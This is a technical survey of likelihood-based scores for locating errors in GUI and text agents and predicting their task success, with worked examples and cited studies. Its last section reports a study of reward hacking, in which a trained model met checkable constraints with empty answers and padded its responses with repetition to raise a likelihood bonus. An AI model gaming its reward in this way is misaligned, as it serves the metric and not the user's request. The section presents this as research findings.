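*GUITAR* looks for weak points across many trajectories instead of within one. It takes the correct and incorrect steps of eight agents on recorded tasks from three Android apps and three websites, groups the screens by purpose, and computes a success rate for each group. On average, 20% of the groups accounted for 60.4% of the failures. Some of this concentration reflects traffic, since the most visited quarter of the groups made up 52% of all steps in the three apps. Even so, extra guidance at the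 weak points raised the share of correct steps by 2.8 percentage points, while guidance on every screen lowered it by 3.2.

The same grouping would help with replay scores. A single low score may come from an odd instruction or a wrong label. But if an agent scores low on date pickers in ten recordings, it probably has a problem with them.

Neither *GUITAR* nor GraceBench uses token probabilities, and the likelihood results above come from text-only agents and robots, so we don't yet know how well the three rules find the failing step of a GUI run. Anyone with an open-weight agent could test this by saving the token probabilities during a few hundred rollouts, having people mark the decisive step in each failed run, and counting how often each rule picks that step or one of the two after it. The rules should beat both a random guess and a fixed position. In the shorter Who&When runs, the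 decisive error was on average the fourth of nine steps, so always choosing the fourth step may be hard to beat.

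## Comparing two likelihoods of the same action

A low log-probability can mean that an action is a poor choice, or only that its text is hard to predict, as with a long search query. If a second log-probability of the same text depends on predictability in the same way, subtracting it removes much of that influence. The difference is a *log-ratio*:

log p₁(action) − log p₂(action) = log [p₁(action) / p₂(action)]

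One way to compare two likelihoods of the same action is to score it with and without the screenshot. To judge whether an action was good, researchers have compared the scores it gets from a trained agent and from the model that agent started from, or an agent's scores for it before and after seeing the result. Almost all their tests score agents' own responses, not recorded ones.

Suppose we have a copy of the alarm agent from before its last round of training. At step 4, the two versions give these invented probabilities (the rest is on "Custom"):

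| Action | Before training | After training | Log-probability after training | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| click "Every day" | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| click "Weekdays" | 0.01 | 0.04 | −3.22 | +1.39 |

The raw score ranks "Every day" first by a wide margin, but the log-ratio ranks "Weekdays" first. Training made "Weekdays", the correct button, four times as likely, though it is still improbable.

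### Progress Advantage

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, show that under certain conditions this log-ratio measures exactly how good an action is. They call the score *Progress Advantage*. It relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts at tasks and earns rewards for success. A penalty often keeps the model close to a *reference policy*, the version it started from. The agent then maximizes the expected total, over all its actions, of

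r(s, a) − β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

Here r is the reward for action a in situation s, π is the agent's policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and β is the strength of the penalty. Let Q*(s, a) be the best expected total from taking a in s and continuing optimally, without the penalty for a itself. In each situation, the optimal policy maximizes

Σₐ π(a | s) · [Q*(s, a) − β log (π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))]

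Setting the derivative to zero, with the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q*(s, a) / β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal agent thus starts from the reference probabilities and scales each one according to how well the action pays off. Taking logarithms gives

β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = Q*(s, a) − β log Z(s)

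Substituting this into the sum above shows that β log Z(s) is V*(s), the best expected total from situation s. The right-hand side is therefore Q*(s, a) − V*(s), the *advantage* of the action. We don't need a model of the environment, even though it can respond unpredictably, for instance with a pop-up, because Q* already averages over the possible next screens. We usually don't know β, but it is a positive constant, so it doesn't change the ranking.

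It makes more sense to compare the log-ratios of different steps than to check whether each is above zero, because zero does not separate good actions from bad ones. The log-ratio averaged over actions sampled by the optimal agent equals the agent's KL divergence from the reference, which is never negative, so a slightly positive score may be unremarkable.

### Do released models meet the conditions?

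The derivation holds only if the policy is optimal and the reference is the one used in training. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the first condition can hardly be tested for public models, because developers seldom publish full training details. The second condition often fails. For Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3, they used the base model as the reference, although developers usually train a base model on demonstrations before reinforcement learning. The log-ratio then also reflects what the model learned about chat formats and tool syntax. They had a later checkpoint only for Olmo 3, taken after its training on human or model preferences.

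Many current algorithms have no explicit penalty and instead limit, or *clip*, how far an update can move each probability. Oh and colleagues argue that clipping has a similar effect to a penalty because it keeps the policy close to the reference. But clipping normally limits the distance from the policy that produced the latest attempts, so many small updates can still move the policy far from the reference. A policy that stays close to the reference isn't necessarily optimal either.

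One experiment measured how much a wrong reference worsens selection, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained on two puzzle games so that the true reference was known. The trained model made 128 attempts at each of 64 new puzzles per game, and one attempt per puzzle was selected by log-ratio. In Sokoban, where moves have predictable results, selection with the true reference picked a successful attempt every time. Using the base model as the reference beat random selection by only 4.1 percentage points. Using a model with the averaged weights of the base and final models closed about 60% of the gap between the base model and the true reference. In FrozenLake, where an intended move succeeds only 80% of the time, all three references improved selection by a similar amount, but it remained far from perfect.

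The same averaging mostly made the score worse at predicting the failures of Qwen3.5-9B. A merging method that handles conflicting weight changes helped over much of the tested range. There is no reliable way to replace a missing reference yet, but a team that trains its own GUI agent can avoid the problem by keeping the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning.

### Results of Progress Advantage

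In their main tests, Oh and colleagues used text-only agents that serve simulated airline or shop customers through conversation and tool calls. They scored each run and measured how well the score separated successful runs from failed ones. The table shows the range of AUROCs across four models.

| Score | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Advantage | 0.720 to 0.865 | 0.664 to 0.715 |
| Self-Certainty (how peaked the agent's token distributions are) | 0.486 to 0.840 | 0.366 to 0.608 |
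| ThinkPRM-14B (a model trained to judge reasoning steps) | 0.292 to 0.708 | 0.544 to 0.637 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.519 to 0.726 | 0.656 to 0.899 |

These figures overstate how well Progress Advantage performs, because the researchers chose the best of 25 rules for combining tokens and steps separately for each model and domain. With the same rule for all models and domains, its average rank among eight methods worsened from 1.6 to 3.8, compared with 2.0 for Claude and 4.1 for ThinkPRM-14B. The airline domain has only 50 tasks, and Qwen3-14B solved 12% of them, so the 95% interval for that model runs from 0.44 to 0.96.

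Subtracting the reference model's log-probability from the trained model's brought a moderate gain. With the best rule for each, the log-ratio had an average AUROC of 0.732, compared with 0.679 for the trained model's log-probability and 0.695 for the reference model's. In one example, the trained model's log-probability was low for correct tool calls, probably because such strings are rarer than ordinary prose. The reference model's was even lower, so the log-ratio was positive.

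Oh and colleagues chose the lowest-scoring step in each failed Who&When run as the decisive error. On the longer runs, this performed nearly as well as AgenTracer, a model trained by other researchers on 2,500 failed runs with step labels. GPT-4o had written the runs, so neither of the two models whose likelihoods were compared was the agent that acted. Gemma 4 also predicted other agents' failures from their airline runs, with AUROCs of 0.754 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.727 for Qwen3-14B. These results are encouraging for recorded trajectories, whose text the scoring models also didn't write, but none of the tests included screenshots.

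In the alarm example, the confident error shows up in the score only because training had begun to correct it. If training had raised the probability of "Every day" from 0.70 to 0.90, perhaps because few training tasks involved particular days, the wrong press would score +0.25 and look like an improvement.

### Rescoring an action after feedback

Another approach uses one model and two contexts. The agent writes a response, something reveals how it turned out, and the same model scores the response again with that information in its context. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use this to train text-only models and call the method *SDPO*. For token k of response y, with original context x and feedback f, the log-ratio is

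δₖ = log p(yₖ | x, f, y₍<ₖ₎) − log p(yₖ | x, y₍<ₖ₎)

In their example, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and Qwen3-8B writes one. The user then adds, "Don't include n." With this remark in the context, most of the original tokens keep about the same probability, but the tokens responsible for the mistake become less likely.

We can do the same with the press of "Every day". Suppose the feedback is the next screen, which shows seven days ticked. The probabilities below are invented.

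| Token of the agent's response | Without feedback | With feedback | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| click | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.01 |

The agent's own probabilities did not indicate a problem at this step, but the log-ratio is far from zero at the first digit, which determined the button. The log-ratios for the later digits are near zero because those digits follow from the first.

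SDPO trains the model to move its ordinary predictions towards its informed ones, so that it needs no feedback next time. It replaces the advantage with the log-ratio, which gives each possible next token its own value. *GRPO*, the common alternative, gives every token of a response the same credit, based on how the whole response compares with other attempts at the task. On a set of programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%. Such gains suggest that the log-ratios are useful on average, but not that any single one correctly marks an error.

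### HINT and compressed hindsight

In a task with many steps, the choice of feedback matters more. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, first gave the informed model a complete successful run of the same task. Training on the resulting scores lowered a text-only customer service agent's success rate from 27.2% before training to 22.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the informed model favouring actions that match the demonstration, even where the agent's situation calls for something else.

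Their method, *HINT*, reduces hindsight to a short diagnosis of each step:

1. The agent finishes its run without help.
2. A model, by default the agent itself, reads the whole run and its outcome. For each step, it writes what went wrong and, if possible, a better action.
3. The agent rescores its original response at each step. It now sees the diagnosis, the immediate result and the final outcome, but no later actions.

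In one run, the agent looked up a customer's name that it had invented instead of asking for it. The tool replied only that it had found no such user. When the model was given this reply as feedback, its predictions changed most at the invented name. When it was given the diagnosis instead, they changed most at the tool name, where the agent had made the wrong decision. Across all steps with a wrong tool, using the diagnosis instead of the tool's reply raised the tool name's share of the total change from 2.2% to 37.6% and lowered the arguments' share from 39.8% to 9.1%.

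Training with HINT raised the success rate to 34.9%, compared with 30.4% for the immediate result alone and 33.2% for GRPO. But the error is largely located when a model writes the diagnosis, especially if the diagnosis names a better action. The log-ratio then spreads that judgement over the tokens. One of the researchers checked 75 diagnoses and found 58.6% correct, 9.3% partly correct, and the rest wrong or useless.

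### ComputerSD and screenshots as feedback

*ComputerSD* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a desktop computer. After every action, a second model compares the screenshots from before and after, judges the step, and writes what the agent should have done and what it should have avoided. The agent then rescores its response given this advice.

The sign of the log-ratio was almost useless for judging whether a step was correct. The advice lowered the probability of over 80% of the tokens at correct steps. At incorrect steps it raised the probability of nearly 20%, so most tokens there also became less likely. This is expected because the agent sampled its tokens without the advice. For such tokens, the expected log-ratio is minus the KL divergence between the two predictions, so it is never positive. A negative score is therefore normal, and only an unusually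 negative one deserves attention.

Du and colleagues correct for this with the second model's judgement of the step, s. They multiply the log-ratio by s and weight the result by

γ = 1 / (1 + exp(−5 s δ))

Suppose s is +1 for a good step and −1 for a bad one. A token with δ = −0.4 gets a weight of 0.12 at a good step and 0.88 at a bad one. Tokens whose change contradicts the judgement of the step therefore have little effect on training.

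On OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of 361 desktop tasks, ComputerSD raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking from 33.8% to 39.8%. GRPO alone reached 37.9%, or about seven fewer tasks. The gap was larger for EvoCUA-8B, a specialist agent, which reached 47.9% with ComputerSD and 43.8% with GRPO. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking reached only 36.6% without the weighting and 35.0% with advice fixed in advance. Both results are below GRPO, so training with unfiltered or badly matched hindsight can work less well than training without hindsight.

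The next screenshot can also serve as feedback without any written advice. *The Next Screenshot Knows* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for phone agents, using recorded trajectories that already contain that screenshot. The method uses the log-ratio only if the agent's action was wrong and the informed model, which sees the next screenshot, recovers the recorded action. Its success rate on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, was 52.7%, compared with 49.6% for the same filter and extra sampling without the next screenshot, and 47.1% for GRPO alone.

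The filter can miss a real correction because it takes the informed model's most likely token at each position given the agent's earlier tokens. In the alarm task, the informed model would replace the first digit of 210 with a 6 but keep the 1 and the 0, which gives 610. This differs from the recorded coordinate, 640, by 30, and the filter allows a difference of only 20.

For a recorded response, the same comparison may reveal a gap in the agent's knowledge of an app. If a click on "View" is improbable at first but probable once the model sees the menu that opened, the agent probably didn't know what the menu contained. If seeing the next screen doesn't make the click more probable, the recording is worth checking.

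### Echoes of the hint

A log-ratio after feedback measures how the added text changes the model's predictions, and this need not match the quality of the action. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, describe a case in which the two do agree. Let q₁ be the probability of a token in runs that succeed and q₀ its probability in runs that fail. Then

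log (q₁ / q₀) = logit P(success after this token) − logit P(success before it)

where logit p = log [p / (1 − p)]. If an agent with a 50% chance of success presses a button in 40% of its successful runs and 10% of its failed ones, the log-ratio is log 4 = 1.39. The press raises its chance of success to 80%. A model that has read a helpful or a misleading explanation does not necessarily reproduce these two distributions, however. It may simply favour words that occur in the explanation.

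Nguyen and colleagues tested this on the text-only model gpt-oss-20b with problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. A language model read each solution and wrote one helpful and one misleading explanation, and the researchers scored the solution by comparing its likelihood under the two. The scores separated correct solutions from incorrect ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.505. Because each explanation was written about the solution it helped to score, the researchers also tried explanations of other solutions, but the results did not improve consistently. Adding the scores to training reduced accuracy from 64.2% to between 24.2% and 33.9%.

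On biology questions, with the correct answer as the hint, the AUROC for Qwen3-8B was between 0.813 and 0.924, and training with the scores helped. Having the correct answer makes the separation easier, because the informed model can recognize whether the final answer matches it. The score therefore needs to be tested on the kind of task and feedback it will be used with.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, explain how irrelevant tokens can score well. If the model's predictions with and without feedback fit together as parts of one probability distribution, the token log-ratios add up to

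Σₖ δₖ = log [p(f | x, y) / p(f | x)]

The score thus measures how much a response makes the feedback more predictable. Stock phrases can score as high as real reasoning. In one programming example, "To solve this problem efficiently" scored about as high as the choice of algorithm. The proposed correction, *CREDIT*, scores the response again with the same feedback but an unrelated problem, and subtracts a tenth of that log-probability, so a token that would be likely for any problem gets less credit. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses a similar control. It rescores the same responses with an unrelated solution and finds that the signal depends on the informed model's whole prompt.

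### Short answers say little about the path

Feedback can also contain too little information. In *Localizing Credit at the Divergence*, Li, Hong and Lan (2026) gave a text-only model the correct answers to AIME problems, which are at most three digits long. The probabilities of its tokens hardly changed until near the end of the response, and the average absolute log-ratio was 0.039. With complete worked solutions to other mathematics problems, the average was as high as 0.90.

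This follows because a hint with V possible values can carry, on average, at most log V nats of information about the entire response. For 1,000 possible answers, the limit is 6.9 nats, spread over about 500 tokens. If a GUI run's only feedback is success or failure, the limit is log 2 = 0.69 nats for all the steps together. Feedback this short cannot identify the failing step in a long run. HINT's results fit this, since training with only the outcome as feedback raised success from 27.2% to 28.2%, while the diagnosis alone raised it to 33.9%.

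Li, Hong and Lan therefore show the informed model a successful attempt by the same agent at the same problem. The log-ratio stays near zero while the two attempts agree, jumps where they first differ, and fades over the next 10 to 15 tokens. HINT's demonstrations did harm, but they came from another model and covered many steps with changing situations. A GUI run is more like HINT's setting than Li, Hong and Lan's, so a successful run is probably most useful for scoring the first step where the two runs diverge.

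### Separating direction from size

Even with perfect feedback, the size of the score is hard to interpret. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Teacher?*, show that if the informed model behaved exactly like the agent in its successful runs, a step's log-ratio would be log [P(success after the step) / P(success before it)]. This value has the right sign, but a step that raises the chance of success from 2% to 4% gets the same 0.69 as one that raises it from 45% to 90%. With a real informed model, the score is also affected by the model's errors of judgement and preference for certain wording.

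Their correction sets the direction by the change in the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and the size by how much new information the step adds. The log-ratio only distributes the result among the step's tokens. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) uses a simpler rule where the outcome of the run determines the direction and the log-ratio determines only how much credit each token gets. But under this rule, a harmful step in a successful run still gets positive credit.

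Other corrections change what the model scores or learns:

- *EviSD* (2026), a method for text-only search agents, uses the log-ratio only for the content of actions and leaves out reasoning and punctuation.
- Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, also train the agent to predict the environment's response. With Qwen3-8B, this beat SDPO by 6.4 points on customer service tasks.
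- *Learn How to Act from Your Own Interactions* (2026) first trains a GUI agent to follow hints, so that its later rescoring is more reliable.

The rule from *EviSD* is the easiest to adopt for diagnosis without training because the action fields are already separate. The control with an unrelated task adds little compute.

### Requirements and costs

| | Progress Advantage | Rescoring after feedback |
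|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The agent and its reference | The agent only |
| Feedback | None | Next screen, error message, diagnosis or answer |
| Earliest use | Before the software executes the action | After the feedback arrives |
| Extra computing per response | One forward pass through the reference | One forward pass with a longer context |

Both methods need log-probabilities for existing text, which many hosted APIs don't provide. Progress Advantage also needs enough memory for two models, or two separate passes over the saved responses, and both models must split text into the same tokens. Progress Advantage can flag a bad action in time to stop it, whereas rescoring suits analysis of finished runs.

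Writing the feedback can take more compute than scoring actions with it. HINT adds a model call for each run and a forward pass for each step with a diagnosis. Training with HINT still took only 4.87 GPU-hours, compared with 9.60 for GRPO, because it makes one attempt at each task instead of eight. ComputerSD calls its second model after every action and processes about 210 runs per hour, compared with 370 for GRPO. Du and colleagues also had to train that second model first, on 34,188 steps labelled by a larger model, Kimi K3.

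## Whether likelihood on recorded steps predicts task success

Averaging step scores over a set of recordings gives one number per agent, which is useful for choosing a checkpoint or comparing agents because computing it requires no live phone and no reset between attempts. But recordings mostly contain the screens that competent people reached. Someone demonstrating the alarm task does not save the wrong alarm and then fix it, so an agent can neither learn that fix from the recording nor be tested on it. An agent can give every recorded action a high probability and still fail if its few errors lead to screens that no demonstration contains.

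### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for policies that learn by copying an expert. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the training and test inputs come from the same distribution. A policy that acts violates this assumption because its actions determine its later inputs. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states their bound as

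J(expert) − J(policy) ≲ min{H, εH²}

J is the expected total reward over a run of H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". ε is the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert meets. The bound assumes a deterministic expert, who always takes the same action in the same situation.

The square appears because the policy makes about εH errors per run, and each can remove up to H steps' worth of reward if the policy never recovers. With 20 steps, one point per step and a 2% error rate, the policy makes 0.4 errors per run on average. If they all happen at the first step, the policy loses an average of 0.4 × 20 = 8 of the 20 points. If each error lost only the point for its own step, the average loss would be 0.4 points.

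*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a more general bound, RHε, where R is the largest total reward of a run. GUI tasks usually give a single reward, for success. With R = 1, the agent in the example could have a success rate 40 percentage points below the expert's, even though it agrees with the expert on 98% of recorded steps. This is the worst case, in which every deviation from the expert's path ends in failure. The GUI agents tested on GraceBench recovered from more than half of their deviations, so the gap between their success rates and the expert's should be smaller.

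### Log-loss and the length of the task

The classical bound uses an error rate, in which recorded actions with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 count almost the same. Foster, Block and Misra analysed training that minimizes *log-loss*, the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the expert's actions. Developers normally fine-tune on demonstrations this way, and log-loss is the summed score of the recordings with the sign reversed.

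Suppose training chooses among |Π| possible policies using n recorded runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy satisfies

J(expert) − J(policy) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n

The task length H does not appear in the result, so tasks of 5 and 50 steps need the same number of recordings if R is the same. The result assumes that the expert is deterministic and is one of the |Π| policies. It also assumes that |Π| does not grow with H, which is plausible when one network handles all steps.

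The proof avoids compounding per-step errors by comparing whole runs. The policy and the expert see the same screens until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is the same whichever one is acting. The expert's recordings are therefore enough to measure that chance. A run with a disagreement loses at most R in total reward.

For tasks that pay only for success, this argument gives a simple lower limit. If the expert always succeeds and the agent samples its actions according to their probabilities, then

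success rate ≥ exp(average summed log-probability of a recording)

In the replay example from the section on whole trajectories, the log-probabilities of the five acceptable actions add up to −0.72, an average of −0.14 per step. The agent's chance of completing the recorded path is therefore exp(−0.72) = 0.49, which is a lower limit on its chance of task success. A 20-step task with the same average has a sum of −2.9 and a lower limit of only 0.06, so the average must be closer to zero on longer tasks to keep the same limit.

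### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee concerns a sum, so it doesn't identify the step that matters. A total log-probability of −0.72 could come from one doubtful step or from five slightly doubtful ones. The guarantee also averages over tasks, so an agent with a good average may still fail one kind of task every time.

A low total log-probability also doesn't imply failure. The agent from the earlier example that never misses its button gives each exact recorded click a log-probability of −7.38, so after five such clicks the lower limit on its success probability is almost zero. This happens because the limit assumes a deterministic expert, but people don't press the same pixel every time. Scoring the target box instead of the pixel removes this variation.

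Other variation between annotators remains. If half of them open an app from the home screen and half use the search bar, even a perfect copy of their behaviour averages −0.69 at that step. The average log-probability therefore has to be compared with the best achievable value, which is usually unknown. Foster and colleagues also prove a guarantee for experts who vary, but halving its main term takes four times as many recordings, compared with twice as many for experts who do not vary.

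The requirement that the expert be among the possible policies may also fail for GUI agents. Annotators remember earlier screens that the agent's trimmed history leaves out, so the agent may be unable to copy their actions exactly. If even the best available policy disagrees with the expert at some fraction of steps, a bound based on that fraction again grows with the length of the task. The log-loss bound stays independent of length only under a stricter condition, that the best policy's distribution over whole runs is close to the expert's.

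Foster and colleagues mostly met this requirement in their experiments by training a neural network to imitate another of the same architecture. The imitator's shortfall did not grow as they extended episodes from 50 to 500 steps in a simulated walking task and an Atari game. It did grow with sequence length in a bracket-closing task, where longer sequences required a more complex policy. In one training run on the walking task, log-loss on held-out demonstrations tracked reward closely. This supports using likelihood to choose checkpoints, though the walking task is much simpler than operating phone apps.

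### A higher score with a lower success rate

Yang and colleagues constructed a counterexample with no compounding. It has a single decision with three actions: one valid and recorded, one valid but not recorded, and one invalid. Because of partial verifiability, the offline score credits only the recorded action.

| | Recorded action | Other valid action | Invalid action | Log-probability of recording | True success |
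|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −1.61 | 0.9 |
| Policy 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.92 | 0.5 |

The recorded action becomes twice as likely, but the other valid action loses 0.6 of probability, 0.4 of which goes to the invalid action. On the alarm screen, the agent would go from mostly pressing "Custom" to pressing "Every day" half the time. The total probability of all valid actions falls from 0.9 to 0.5, which correctly indicates that the agent got worse. The example proves that such a reversal is possible, but not that it is common in training.

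Yang and colleagues also prove a bound that includes both problems:

success rate ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η)

M is the average probability of the recorded action, and η is the average probability of valid actions that nobody recorded. C is the largest ratio, across situations, of how often the agent visits a situation to how often it appears in the recordings. The bound assumes that every failed run contains an invalid action. It also assumes that the agent never reaches a situation missing from the recordings, which excludes the unfamiliar screens that make errors compound.

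The bound is also very loose. In a task that never shows the same screen twice, each screen makes up 1/H of the recorded steps, but a perfect agent is certain to reach it, so C is at least H. If the agent has a 2% chance of an invalid action at each recorded step, the guarantee for a five-step task is 1 − 5 × 5 × 0.02 = 0.5, and a 20-step task has no guarantee. The formula is more useful for understanding why offline scores are misleading than for predicting a success rate.

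### Offline and online results for GUI agents

Yang and colleagues saved checkpoints while training 3- and 7-billion-parameter agents by reinforcement learning on recorded steps. They compared each checkpoint's accuracy on 398 corrected AndroidControl steps with its success rate on AndroidWorld, where the agent operates a live Android emulator. Some training runs included *KL regularization*, a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

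| Checkpoints | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| With KL regularization | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Without KL regularization | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The Pearson correlation over all checkpoints was 0.76. Training reward rose similarly with and without the penalty, but without it the agents' results got worse on both the recorded steps and the live tasks, and their entropy dropped sharply. Yang and colleagues explain that the penalty limits both the drift towards unfamiliar screens and the shift of probability between valid actions. Neither problem arises in tasks that consist of a single click with a known target. For such tasks, scores on two grounding benchmarks had a correlation of about 0.98 without the penalty.

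The gap between 0.89 and 0.63 is suggestive, but it could be due to chance because the reported p-values imply only about 14 checkpoints per group. Checkpoints from the same run also resemble one another, which further weakens the evidence.

Offline accuracy distinguishes very different agents better than similar ones. Yang and colleagues tested 13 single-model agents on both benchmarks, with AndroidWorld success rates from 3.5% to 42.6%. Their published scores give a Spearman correlation of about 0.86. But three ways of fine-tuning the same 3-billion-parameter model produced almost the same offline accuracy and quite different success rates:

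| Fine-tuning | Accuracy on recorded steps | AndroidWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 45.7% | 5.2% |
| Also with examples without reasoning | 45.5% | 11.3% |
| Also with more weight on action tokens | 44.5% | 13.0% |

The version with the highest offline accuracy had the lowest success rate, although the accuracy differences are too small to mean much. AndroidWorld has only 115 usable tasks, so the success rates correspond to 6, 13 and 15 completed tasks.

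None of these results uses log-probability as the offline score, and accuracy and log-probability can move in opposite directions. Suppose training raises the probability of the recorded action from 0.45 to 0.90 at nine steps but lowers it from 0.10 to 0.0001 at a tenth. The agent now matches far more recorded actions, but the tenth step pulls its average log-probability down from −0.95 to −1.02. If the action recorded at that step is wrong, the lower score doesn't mean the agent is worse.

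### A robot study with 930 rollouts

The most detailed comparison of offline scores with real runs is *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026). Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a robot arm putting a green ball in a basket, scored 82 checkpoints on 25 held-out demonstrations, and compared the scores with 930 rollouts on the real arm.

The scores were the policy's own training loss and its *action error*, the average distance between predicted and demonstrated joint positions. Neither score is a token likelihood. One of the four policies learns to predict positions directly, and the other three learn to remove artificial noise from demonstrated movements. The results are therefore evidence about held-out imitation scores in general, but only indirect evidence about log-probabilities.

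Lower action error was correlated with higher success for every kind of policy, but more demonstrations improve both. Cowling therefore calculated the correlation that the number of demonstrations alone would produce, then compared only models trained on the same demonstrations from different random starting points, or *seeds*. The table includes two versions of Diffusion Policy, one trained on demonstrations without the idle moments before the demonstrator first moves. If action error is useful for predicting success, the two should have a clearly negative correlation.

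| Policy | All checkpoints | Expected from the number of demonstrations | Same demonstrations, different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, full demonstrations | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

None of the correlations in the last column differs significantly from zero. Most checkpoints had only ten rollouts, so their success rates are uncertain by about 15 percentage points, and the study could have missed a weak relationship. But some differences between seeds were large. Four SmolVLA models trained on the same 200 demonstrations started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts, although their action errors differed by only about 1%.

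With 200 demonstrations, action error and success had a correlation of +0.90 across the policies, so policies with higher error tended to succeed more. Diffusion Policy trained on full demonstrations had the lowest error and succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. The correlation is partly due to the measurement, because errors grow the further ahead a policy predicts, and Cowling scored ACT over 100 time steps but Diffusion Policy over 24. SmolVLA and π0.5 allow a fair comparison because both predict 50 time steps ahead. Their errors were almost the same, at 4.98 and 5.11, but they succeeded in 38% and 73% of rollouts.

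### A failure that demonstrations cannot contain

In the most common failure, the arm never left its resting position. This happened in 96% of the rollouts for Diffusion Policy trained on full demonstrations and 47% for SmolVLA, but none for ACT or π0.5. Held-out demonstrations can't contain this failure because the demonstrator always moved. A policy that stays still can even score well on the idle moments before a movement, when staying still is the correct prediction.

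When Cowling removed those moments from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70 for matched Diffusion Policy models. Their held-out scores nevertheless became slightly worse, although the trimmed and untrimmed test sets are not fully comparable. Lighting also affected the results, because the test room was dimmer than the room in the recordings. In brighter light, checkpoints that had started in 2 of 50 rollouts started in 16 of 50.

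A GUI agent could fail in the same way if its demonstrations contain many "wait" actions on loading screens. It would score well for waiting there, and the recordings would contain no example of a run in which it waits forever. For the robot, Cowling proposes showing each policy the opening images of held-out demonstrations and checking whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. The equivalent test for a GUI agent is to show it a fully loaded screen after several "wait" actions and measure the probability that it waits again.

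The offline score predicted success much better once the arm had started. Among SmolVLA rollouts that started, action error and success had a correlation of −0.81. SmolVLA and π0.5 had similar errors, and their success rates after starting were also similar, at 71% and 73%. This is a good reason to record the kind of failure in each rollout. A GUI agent's held-out score may predict how often it presses the right button on ordinary screens, even if it cannot predict how often the agent gets stuck in a loop.

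Action error was also useful for deciding when to stop training. ACT's error levelled off within 20 to 40% of the planned training, while Diffusion Policy with 100 or more demonstrations was still improving at the end. The training loss would have been a bad guide for Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, because on held-out demonstrations it rose two- to fivefold during training while the error of the movements they produced fell by up to 29%.

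The same controls apply when testing log-probability on GUI agents. Comparing a checkpoint trained on 1,000 recordings with one trained on 100,000 will almost certainly produce a correlation, but that correlation may reflect only the amount of data. Comparing checkpoints trained on the same recordings is a stricter test, but it requires many rollouts. With 115 tasks and success rates near 30%, two checkpoints' success rates must differ by about 12 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

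### When likelihood becomes the training target

Agents assign higher likelihood to steps from their training set than to new ones, and ranking agents by their scores on training steps can even reverse their order by task success. Cowling also scored the checkpoints on 12 demonstrations that every model had seen in training. The models trained on only those 12 fitted them almost perfectly but had the lowest success rates. Higher loss on these demonstrations therefore correlated with higher success (+0.86 for ACT).

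Rewarding a model for the likelihood of text it writes itself causes a different problem. The RLPR method described earlier scores a fixed reference answer. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) instead tested a reward for the likelihood of a text-only model's own responses. The model had to answer requests with constraints that a program could check, such as including exactly five numbers.

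They started from Qwen3-1.7B and rewarded it for the share of constraints its response satisfied. Training on this reward alone encouraged short responses that met the constraints but barely answered the request. One possible remedy was a bonus for responses that would be likely given the request without the constraints. A frozen copy of the original model scored each response, and if the response satisfied any constraint, the bonus was

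0.1 · exp(average log-probability per token)

The table shows the average results. A language model rated quality from 1 to 10.

| Model | Average log-likelihood | Rated quality | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −1.50 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraint reward only | −5.91 | 2.16 | 152 |
| With likelihood bonus | −0.68 | 1.91 | 1,677 |

With the bonus, the model learned to repeat itself, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.71 to 0.18. A phrase that has already occurred several times is easy to predict, so each repetition raises the average log-probability. The incentive was small, since raising that average from −1.50 to −0.68 increases the bonus only from about 0.02 to 0.05. Rated quality also fell without the bonus, so the bonus did not cause the whole decline, but it did replace short, empty responses with long, repetitive ones.

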